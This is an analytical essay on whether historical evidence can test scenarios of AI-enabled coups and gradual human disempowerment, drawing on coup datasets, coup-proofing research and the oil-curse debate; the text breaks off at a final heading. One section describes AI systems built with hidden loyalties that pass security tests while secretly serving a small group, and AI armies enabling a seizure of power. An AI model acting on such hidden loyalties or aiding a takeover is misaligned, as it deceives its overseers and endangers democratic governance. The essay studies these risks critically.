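A falling labour share need not make workers poorer. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, point out that the average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If labour's share falls from 60% to 50% while output per hour rises from $100 to $130, the average wage rises from $60 to $65 an hour. In the US, labour's share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Autor and Kausik estimate that falling labour shares accounted for about 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that, in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, labour's share is still above the level that would maximise wages.

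This result depends on competition and on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. If labour's share falls because companies have gained market power, wages fall too. The result also doesn't hold under full automation, because a labour share of zero means a wage of zero however large output becomes. Where it applies, the result is good evidence against the claim that automation must impoverish workers. It doesn't contradict the claim that workers lose power, because people in the revolt example could also become richer while their share shrank. Autor and Kausik warn that democracy may be at risk if workers don't own much of the capital.

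Citizens may own more capital in future. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that AI could concentrate or spread ownership, depending largely on how expensive it is to develop and adopt. Governments can also own capital on citizens' behalf, as Norway does through its oil fund. Boix adds that elections in advanced democracies push parties to respond when inequality rises. Saint-Paul's oligarchs face no such pressure because the model gives voters no control over policy. The two reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about who governs.

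Shared ownership would replace lost wages, but a ruler with a loyal AI army could cancel ordinary people's shares. Rich shareholders would have some reason to object, because the ruler could cancel theirs next. This would protect ordinary people less if the ruler could take from small shareholders alone, or if the rich were part of the winning coalition and expected part of what was taken.

Page argues that AI could strengthen citizens directly. They could use it to check politicians' claims against evidence and past statements, which now takes time and expertise. In an experiment with about 3,000 participants, people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches the expenses of members of parliament for suspicious claims and publishes what it finds. Page's optimistic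 scenario requires that AI serve each user's interests and that AI companies have little central influence over what it tells people.

The experiment doesn't show that AI gives citizens a new advantage, because the gains were about as large as those from ordinary internet searches. Better information also helps only if people can act on it, by voting someone out or taking them to court. And a ruler may decide whether citizens keep these tools. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, free information makes people more productive but also makes revolt easier. A government that needs its citizens' taxes has a reason to tolerate the greater risk of revolt for the sake of productivity, while one that lives on AI revenue would lose much less by cutting off citizens' access to AI.

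## What a historical case can and cannot test

History is the obvious place to check what models of revolt and redundancy assume about how rulers, soldiers and workers behave, but it is much less useful for checking a whole scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates a sudden AI takeover with the coup of 11 September 1973, in which Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper uses the coup as an example of an established system losing control quickly, in a way that is difficult to prevent or reverse, and acknowledges that humans carried out all of it. But the Chilean generals needed soldiers to obey them, and AI removes that need in the AI coup scenario. The case therefore supports the widely accepted point that a government can fall in a day, but it can't show whether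 one would fall to plotters who had machines and no troops. The new order was also not permanent, since Chile had an elected president again in 1990.

No historical case can test what happens when a state's army can operate without people, because no state has ever had such an army. But a scenario is a chain of claims, and history can test the ones that concern only people.

### Splitting the coup scenario

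Reduced to its core, the coup scenario makes three claims:

1. Coups fail when soldiers refuse to take part.
2. AI systems would not refuse.
3. Nothing else would stop the coup.

History bears directly only on the claim about soldiers, and that claim is ambiguous. It could mean that a refusal is enough to defeat a coup, or that refusals explain most failed coups. The scenario depends on the second claim. Suppose that 50 out of 100 coup attempts failed, 30 of them because soldiers refused. Without refusals, the success rate would rise from 50% to at most 80%. If refusals explained only five of the failures, it would rise to at most 55%. These figures omit any coups that were never attempted because the plotters expected their soldiers to refuse.

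The behaviour of conscripts a century ago cannot show whether AI systems would refuse illegal orders, because that depends on how developers train the systems and who can change their instructions. Testers could investigate it by giving a system such orders in a simulation.

History can only partly test the claim that nothing else would stop the coup. Historians can list other things that have stopped coups, such as strikes and foreign pressure, but can't tell which of them would still work. Jedlička (2026) raises a similar problem for gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity*, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, as if people wouldn't organise against their own disempowerment. Jedlička's counterexamples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots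 of 1830–1834, in which rioters attacked threshing machines. These are decent evidence that people will resist but poor evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička concedes that its direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička calls the paper's historical analogies "mainly heuristic", which seems right.

Likewise, history can test only part of the gradual disempowerment scenario. Historians can examine whether the need for people has limited how badly economies and states treated them, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, but not whether AI will remove that limit.

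### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

A reference class is the set of past cases that an investigator treats as comparable. Writing down the membership rule before looking at outcomes is safest, because people tend to remember spectacular cases and then look for what those cases have in common.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how studying only successful cases can mislead. Many scholars believed that repressing labour helped poor countries grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all grown fast while repressing it. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for banned or state-run unions or severe violence against workers, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation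 in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. The slow-growing countries, which the scholars had not examined, had repressed their workers just as often. Likewise, someone who studied only Chile and other famous coups might conclude that secrecy and a united officer corps bring success, without knowing how many failed coups also had both.

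Fixing the rule in advance doesn't settle which rule is right. "All coup attempts since 1945" gives hundreds of cases, but most are in countries unlike the ones that lead in AI. "Coup attempts in rich democracies" is closer to the scenario but gives very few. The choice can greatly change the result. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that different ways of using reference classes gave starting estimates of AI-caused human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For AGI's control over the resources that humans now have, the range was 5% to 60%. Disputes of this kind often turn into what *The Outside View isn't magic* calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that only its own examples belong. One partial remedy is to report the answer for every defensible class and trust only the conclusions that hold in most of them.

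When cases are few, investigators can compare two that are alike in most respects but differ in the factor of interest. The sociologist Theda Skocpol did this in her well-known theory of revolutions, in which a foreign threat pushes a state into reforms, an upper class with its own source of wealth blocks them, and peasants take advantage of the split. Prussia and Japan faced threats at least as severe as France's, but their upper classes had no independent source of wealth, and neither country had a revolution. However, two countries always differ in many other ways, so an investigator who already knows the outcomes can usually find a pair that fits the theory. Gisselquist notes in *Paired comparison and theory development* that scholars quite commonly admit to constructing their pairs after the fact.

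Geddes tested Skocpol's link between foreign threats and revolution on Latin American countries that had the social structure the theory requires. Skocpol had not tested the link with contrasting cases. In seven cases, a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution within 20 years. Only Bolivia, which was defeated in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes admits that the countries were not a random sample and that the measure of threat was crude. Even so, the seven defeats without a revolution are more informative than another famous revolution would have been. For the coup scenario, the equivalent evidence is a coup that succeeded even though many soldiers refused to cooperate.

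### Tracing what happened in one case

Comparing cases can show that refusals and failed coups occur together. An investigator can use process tracing to find out whether a refusal caused a particular failure. This means following the events in order and looking for evidence that favours one explanation over another.

In a hoop test, the investigator looks for something that must have happened if the claim is true. For example, if soldiers ended a coup by refusing orders, some of them must have refused before the plotters gave up. If the first refusal came afterwards, the claim is wrong. An earlier refusal is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because the plotters may have given up for some other reason. In a smoking-gun test, the investigator looks for something that would be very hard to explain unless the claim were true, such as a message in which the leader calls off the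 coup because a tank regiment won't move. Most leaders leave no such message, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the claim.

The tests differ in how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a change of belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

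Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely gives it odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. With some invented probabilities, and a starting belief of 50%, the two tests work out like this:

| | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
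| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking-gun test | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Ten independent cases that each double the odds of a hypothesis raise them from even to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But suppose the soldiers in all ten cases refused because the same foreign power, which paid their wages, told them to. Because the cases share a cause, they provide little more evidence than a single case, and the probability should stay close to 67%. If the cases fall into three independent groups, the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. An investigator who finds ten refusals in one region and decade should therefore look for a common cause before counting them as ten independent cases.

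### When something has never happened

If a historian found 60 coup attempts in which most of the army refused to take part, and all of them failed, the historian still couldn't rule out a success rate of up to about 5% by the usual 95% standard. When each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for estimating this upper limit to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They can divide 3 by the number of patients if they have had more than 30. For 60 attempts, this gives 5%.

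The calculation requires the attempts to be independent. If the 60 attempts came from 12 separate episodes, each with several linked attempts, the upper bound would rise to about 22%.

An upper bound is also higher than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can cause errors in later calculations. If the historian starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the average estimate after 60 failures is 1.6%. Another standard "neutral" starting point gives 0.8%. A planner who used the upper bound of 5% would therefore overestimate the danger by a factor of three to six. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", by using all the available information and stating the remaining uncertainty.

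### Beyond the range of the record

The 5% bound applies only to attempts like those 60. There have been no coup attempts by machine armies, so the historical record is compatible with any success rate for them, from 0% to 100%.

The disempowerment scenario has the same gap, because every past society depended on human labour. Suppose researchers scored how much governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and found scores from 90% down to 30%. Suppose also that each ten-point fall in dependence reduced citizens' influence by two points on a 100-point scale. If that trend continued in a straight line to zero dependence, citizens would lose only six more points. But their influence might instead collapse once dependence fell below 10%. Both hypotheses predict the same figures for every country in the data, so the data give no reason to favour either the reassuring extrapolation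 or the alarming one.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts such catastrophes with asteroid strikes. Scientists can collect data on the danger from asteroids without waiting for an impact, and with enough data, people who started with different assumptions reach similar estimates. Estimates for an unprecedented catastrophe still depend largely on the starting assumptions.

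A study's end date can also mislead. The economist Albert Hirschman argued, in a study of Chile that ended in 1961, that competing groups eventually learn that inflation is futile. Inflation there had recently fallen from 33% to 5% before rising to 10%. Geddes extended the figures to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. The dip is easier to explain by the policies of a conservative president who had won with 31% of the vote. Studies of entrenchment are especially prone to this mistake because a dictatorship still in power when the study ends can easily look permanent.

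### Which cases to study

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas proposed research projects that included studies of several historical parallels. Four are Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns and in the Meiji Restoration that ended their rule, how Norway avoided becoming a rentier state, the East India Company's rule in India, and the fall of aristocracies, especially where it involved little bloodshed, as in Britain. For these, Douglas asks how and why the shift happened as it did, and how power moved across several parts of society. The other parallels are technologies: the printing press and other early information technologies, the internet, and recommendation algorithms. Douglas asks what each one changed, particularly in the balance of power and in culture and morality, and by what mechanism. Douglas also asks when property rights, currencies and legal rights have become unstable.

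The questions about mechanisms suit process tracing well. As a sample, though, the list has the flaw that Geddes describes, because most of the cases were chosen for how they turned out. Researchers should compare Norway with oil states whose citizens lost influence, and Britain's aristocracy with aristocracies that kept their power. Geddes thinks studies of hand-picked cases are ideal for developing ideas but can't test them, so Douglas's list is probably best used as a starting point.

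### Is AI too new for precedent?

A sceptic might say that this effort is not worthwhile because AI has no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. According to *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, they argue that forecasts of unique or rare events should not guide policy unless the system involved is purely physical.

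This is a good reason to distrust a single number for the whole scenario, but a weaker reason to ignore history, because the scenarios rest on claims about the past. If leaders never really depended on the generals and officials whom Stead and Hobbs think AI could replace, replacing them changes much less than the coup scenario assumes. A sceptic can therefore use history to challenge a scenario, and its defenders can't dismiss the challenge just because AI is new.

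Precedents can also be useful when they fit badly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with many uses, developed largely by private companies. Hatz replies that such differences can be lessons too. For example, AI chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, so inspections modelled on nuclear ones would need another way to locate them. Hatz also repeats the literature's warnings that nobody can rerun history with one event removed, that the nuclear age is a single case, and that its records may be biased.

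Having too few cases is less of a problem for the claim about soldiers, because political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of coup attempts, including failed ones.

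## The coup scenario against the record of coups

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar made the fullest case for the scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (April 2025). They argue that even an established democracy could fall, and examine the three kinds of control over AI listed in Davidson's summary: loyalty to a leader, hidden loyalties and exclusive access.

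If AI systems are loyal to the head of an institution, that leader no longer has to find enough soldiers and civil servants willing to break the law. A president could openly ask for military AI that follows orders from the top and justify it on grounds of speed and security.

Alternatively, the loyalty could be hidden. The leaders of an AI project might build systems that pass the buyer's security tests and appear to serve whoever deploys them, but actually serve the project's leaders. If a government bought such systems for its army, those leaders could use them to overthrow it.

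Finally, a few insiders with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to gather power, for instance by building their own armed force, until a coup became feasible.

The coup scenario rests on the claim that, in the past, nobody could seize a state without the cooperation of many other people. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, sensibly opens with how people stage coups without AI. The claim could mean that many people have to take part in a coup, or that a few take part and many others have to stand aside. The record fits the second version much better, which affects how much difference AI would make.

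### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove a country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They merged 14 earlier lists into a set of 2,141 possible events and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They excluded more than 800, including rebellions, popular protests and plots that nobody had acted on. The final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

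The count has since passed 490, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successes in the same data by 2024, so the overall success rate is still about half. These totals will change, since Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival list that defines coups differently, has 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a similar success rate of 54%.

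Coup attempts fell from about a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. The success rate peaked around 1970 and 1980 and then fell until the turn of the century. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. This may not be a revival, because 12 or more successes would occur about 12% of the time if the true rate were still 50%. In Africa, 11 military takeovers succeeded and five failed between 2020 and December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

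For the AI scenario, the bigger difficulty is that the definition leaves out several of the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind:

| What AI provides | Who seizes power | Would Powell and Thyne count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to an institution's head | A general who removes the president | Yes |
| Loyalty to an institution's head | A president who shuts down parliament and the courts | No, because the president stays in office |
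| Hidden loyalty | Executives of an AI company | No, because they are outside the state |
| Exclusive access | Senior officials | Yes, if they remove the head of government |
| Exclusive access | Company insiders | No |

Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups, in which leaders already in office seize extra power, so their success rate applies to only part of the scenario.

The dataset also doesn't give the reasons for failure, so it can't show how many plots collapsed because soldiers refused to help. Individual cases suggest that some did. A 1962 coup attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne use this case to explain why they include coups begun by civilians. They argue that the military often enters later and decides the outcome, so a list of purely military coups would overstate the success rate.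 Plots abandoned for fear that soldiers would refuse don't appear in the dataset. The Cline Center's list of 281 conspiracies might include some of these, but governments also invent conspiracies to justify repression.

### Why soldiers pick a side

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies why some coups succeed, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Officers outside the plot have to choose a side quickly. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, they find it hard to tell whether the coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

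Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at −10, and gets an extra 2 from siding with the government because he mildly prefers it. If q is the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, he joins when

20q − 10 > 12 − 20q,

which means when q is above 55%. If he mildly preferred the plotters instead, he would join at anything above 45%. His sympathies hardly matter, and his guess about the outcome matters a great deal. Only strong convictions change this. An officer who valued loyalty to the constitution at 20 would never join, however certain the coup was to succeed.

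Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable, and how they do it depends on their rank. Singh sorted ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 by whether they began with top officers, the middle ranks or ordinary soldiers. Generals can organise a coup through meetings and the normal chain of command. Majors and colonels can't, so they tend to seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Ordinary soldiers usually have to fight, and they succeed least often. They did succeed in June 1979, after soldiers freed Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer on trial for a failed mutiny three weeks earlier, and took him to the radio station. Both sides claimed victory on the radio during the day, and the government of senior officers fell.

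In a review for *Australian Outlook*, Sutton thought highly of the book's data. I would still be careful about inferring cause and effect from the statistics alone, since plotters who are already strong will also find it easier to capture a radio station. The interviews help because participants could explain why they had changed sides.

If Singh is right, a coup needs only a small active force, provided everyone else believes it will win. AI then wouldn't have to replace a whole army to make coups easier. A few thousand machines that certainly won't desert might convince the remaining human officers that resistance is pointless. But by the same theory, AI could also protect against coups. A machine guard that obeys only lawful commands wouldn't give in because a radio broadcast claimed the plotters had won, so the small, daring coups that worked in Ghana would fail against it.

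### Moscow and Antananarivo

On 19 August 1991, the Soviet vice-president, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior announced that they had taken charge because President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill. He was not ill; they had confined him to his holiday house in Crimea. Formally, they commanded nearly every armed person in the country, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August. They called off the attack after several generals stalled and officers of Alpha, the KGB unit meant to lead it, declined to take part. The defence minister ordered the troops out of the city the next day.

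The refusal came before the withdrawal, so the claim that soldiers stopped the coup passes the hoop test. Other explanations remain possible, because the plotters hesitated from the start and it is disputed how firmly they ordered the assault. The officers also told their stories after Yeltsin had won, when everyone had reason to say they had been on his side. If Alpha had consisted of machines that obeyed the head of the KGB, an order to attack would probably have succeeded, but someone would still have had to give it.

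In Madagascar, by contrast, the soldiers' independence helped a coup succeed. The military seized power on 14 October 2025 after weeks of protests led largely by young people. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, the elite unit that backed the protesters and forced President Andry Rajoelina to flee had helped bring him to power in a coup in 2009. The coup succeeded because the people the president relied on could change sides, and a guard of loyal machines might have kept him in office.

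So human soldiers sometimes prevent a seizure of power and sometimes carry one out. Replacing them with AI could well reduce the number of coups, partly because machines would not have the grievances over pay and casualties that lie behind some coups. Janes links the discontent before the August 2026 attempt in Niger to low and late pay and to heavy losses, with 1,266 members of the security forces killed since the 2023 coup. But fewer coups would not be reassuring if the reason was that rulers had become impossible to remove.

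### How states protect themselves

Rulers have long tried to make coups harder, and political scientists call these efforts coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria describes the usual methods. Rulers give the most sensitive commands to relatives or members of their own sect, build a second army to balance the first, and set up several security agencies that watch the soldiers and one another. These methods make it harder for plotters to coordinate, but they also tend to make armies worse at fighting wars.

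Erica De Bruin tested the second-army method, called counterbalancing, with data on security forces in more than a hundred countries. She found that coup attempts were more likely to fail where rulers had counterbalanced the military, but she did not find that attempts were less common. Creating a new rival force made an attempt more likely in the following year, presumably because officers expected the new force to weaken them and acted while they could.

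Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is a new form of counterbalancing. De Bruin's results moderately support this proposal, since they suggest that dividing a state's forces makes coups fail. They also suggest that the transition could be dangerous, because generals who expect machines to replace them have a reason to strike first. Using several providers also achieves little if all their systems take orders from the same president.

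Democracies mostly rely on other protections, such as professional norms in the army, authority divided among many institutions, and a widespread belief that only elections give anyone the right to rule. In the officer's calculation above, these protections raise the value of loyalty to the constitution and make everyone expect a coup to fail.

Wealth also seems to protect democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, the year before its last coup. Income per person there was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $18,000 today. Democracies above that line had survived for a combined 736 years without a collapse. By the rule of three, that record is too short to exclude a risk as high as 0.4% a year, or about 18% over 50 years.

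There have since been exceptions. Thailand was above the line when its army overthrew an elected government in 2006. Turkey and Hungary were well above it when their elected leaders weakened the courts and the press. In 2020 V-Dem, a Swedish institute that scores political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy. The finding still holds up reasonably well for military coups in rich countries, which remain extremely rare.

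Whether wealth would still protect democracy with AI depends on why it does so now. Perhaps people in rich countries have too much to lose from a failed coup, in which case the protection weakens if AI makes failure unlikely. If the protection comes from professional officers who won't obey illegal orders, replacing those officers with AI would remove it. Wealth might also create many independent companies, newspapers and courts that can obstruct a new regime, and AI would not necessarily remove those. The income figures are consistent with all three explanations.

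### Leaders who are already in office

Most democracies that fail now are brought down by their own elected leaders rather than by military coups. Milan Svolik estimated in 2019 that such takeovers accounted for about four in five recent democratic breakdowns. The leader fills the courts with allies, takes over the broadcasters, rewrites the election rules and keeps holding elections that the opposition can hardly win. Sudden coups still happen, and DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) counted two that succeeded and one that was foiled within eight weeks. But coups are concentrated in poorer countries, and many replace one undemocratic government with another.

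For a rich democracy, then, the more relevant version of the scenario is a leader who gradually replaces officials with obedient AI. Historically, leaders who took power gradually needed even more cooperation than coup plotters, and for longer. They needed judges to approve the changes, officials to apply them and police to enforce them. But these people never all had to choose a side at once. Each step may look legal, and an official who resigns in protest can be replaced by someone more willing. Even without AI, refusal is therefore a weaker defence against this kind of leader than it was against the plotters in Moscow.

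Each kind of takeover can also lead to the other. Timoneda and co-authors argue that failed coups often lead dictators to take more power for themselves. After a failed coup by part of Turkey's army in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. A purge on that scale used to be difficult because the replacements had to be both loyal and competent.

### Can a dictator automate his staff?

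That drawback is one side of what political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off. A brilliant general can win wars but also lead a coup, so dictators often prefer mediocre people who owe them everything, and their states govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier on how AI could ease this trade-off.

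AI can help a ruler watch subordinates. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. AI can also replace subordinates. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both are statements of intent and don't show that a government can run this way.

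Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that the ruler would be safer. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge that work. A few engineers could delay a warning or change which threats the system flags without the ruler's circle noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Officials can resist too. Local governments in China began to roll back Zero Trust in 2019 because it had caught so many officials. Most autocracies will also have to rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June.

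This is a good objection to the idea that a dictator can simply buy independence from other people, but a weaker one to the coup scenario as a whole. Engineers who can blind a ruler are the sort of small group that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, so the argument moves the danger from the ruler to the engineers. It also assumes that AI will keep needing human engineers. Gunitsky expects this for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. The coup scenario assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts, and such AI could presumably maintain itself.

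Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) raise a different problem in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags innocent people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think that better engineering can't remove it. Regimes then alternate between crackdowns and sudden retreats.

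The dilemma is severe when plotters are rare. Suppose there are 100 plotters among a million people. A system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter setting that catches half the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag only about 1,000 innocent people, but it will miss 50 plotters.

A ruler who fears a coup has a much easier task, because he mainly has to watch senior officers. If ten of 1,000 officers are plotting, the first setting catches nine of them and wrongly flags about ten others. Many dictators would accept that error rate. The argument also depends on the backlash being able to hurt the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite China's abrupt retreat from its zero-Covid policy after protests in late 2022. This shows that a powerful surveillance state can give way, but that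 state still depended on its people's work and on human officials and police. Their argument describes today's autocracies well but is less informative about one that no longer needs those people.

### Where the evidence runs out

Singh's interviews, the failure in Senegal and the methods of coup-proofing are good evidence that plotters need other people at least to stand aside. Rulers would be unlikely to have spent so much on rival armies if soldiers' choices didn't matter. The evidence that refusals explain *most* failures is much weaker, because the main datasets record outcomes but not causes. Sudden coups in rich democracies have been very rare, so there are too few cases to say much else about them.

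History also doesn't show that a seizure of power would last. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, and many rulers who came to power in a coup later lost it in another. The claim that an AI-backed regime would avoid being overthrown in this way is based entirely on reasoning about AI.

The remaining links are also forecasts. AI would have to become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, governments would have to hand over that work before they could check whom the systems obey, and a small group would have to control the best systems while rivals had nothing comparable. Past coups are not evidence for or against any of these developments. They do show why it matters so much whom the systems obey, because a machine guard could stop a coup if it followed the law but make one nearly unstoppable if it followed one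 person.

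## The disempowerment scenario against states that did not need their people

The disempowerment scenario rests on the claim that people can lose influence without a coup when the state stops depending on their work, taxes or military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw partly on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for money and soldiers. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships that needed educated workers gave way to democracies after about two generations.

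These cases show people gaining influence as states came to need them, which doesn't imply that people lose influence when the need ends. A right that workers won by striking may survive because courts enforce it or because parties compete for the workers' votes. States that stopped needing their people, or never needed them much, are therefore a better test, and the best-studied of these rely on oil revenue.

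### Oil and democracy

An oil field employs few people and can fund a whole government. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy and allowing for income, religion and earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which take far more people to produce, had no such effect. That contrast favours the disempowerment claim over the vaguer idea that natural wealth is bad for politics.

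Ross also tried to explain how oil had this effect. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%, so most of the effect remained unexplained. Oil reduced democracy much less in richer countries. By Ross's estimates, a new field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by about 0.9 points if income per person was $800, but by under 0.2 points if it was $8,000.

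Comparisons between countries can mislead because Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, and Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in such a test. A decade later, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based a full challenge on such comparisons, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found that in only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals did democracy tend to fall as resource income rose. The two rose together in 19 countries, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

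Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Most of those two centuries can't test the claim, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits in the developing world. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The effect of oil appears soon afterwards:

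| | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If those later rates held for all 22 years, 56% of dictatorships without oil would become democracies, but only 29% of those with it. Among major producers, whose rate was 0.74% a year, 15% would.

Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the evidence from their 53 countries. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but this isn't evidence against an oil curse, because states without oil became more democratic much faster. Comparing a country only with its own past can't show how it would have developed without oil.

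The reply is convincing about timing, and it suggests that oil's effect depends on who collects the revenue. But Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove that government control of the profits caused the change. They also estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers since the mid-1980s.

Ross's 2015 review of the field still found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner think the evidence comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that might never have become independent without oil. Neighbours absorbed similar territories that had no oil, so the data lack the cases most needed for comparison. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Latin America's oil producers, including Mexico,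 became democratic, as did Indonesia, and Smith and Waldner suspect that oil sometimes helps new democracies survive. Ross's first study partly supports their point about the Arabian Peninsula, since controlling for the region reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60%.

Writers on AI often skip this debate. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on each use of an AI model, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil while most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are far richer than most countries. Their citizens lack political power more than income, so their disempowerment is closer to relative than to absolute.

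The history of oil also suggests a risk in the proposed tax. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while companies kept the profits, but it seems to have hindered democracy once governments collected them. A government that taxed AI successfully could support people who had lost their jobs, but it would come to depend on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe the result as a shifted burden, in which citizens would lose economic leverage over the state and the state would gain it over them. Leaving the profits with AI companies would avoid this, but people without wages would then depend on the companies.

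### Norway and Guyana

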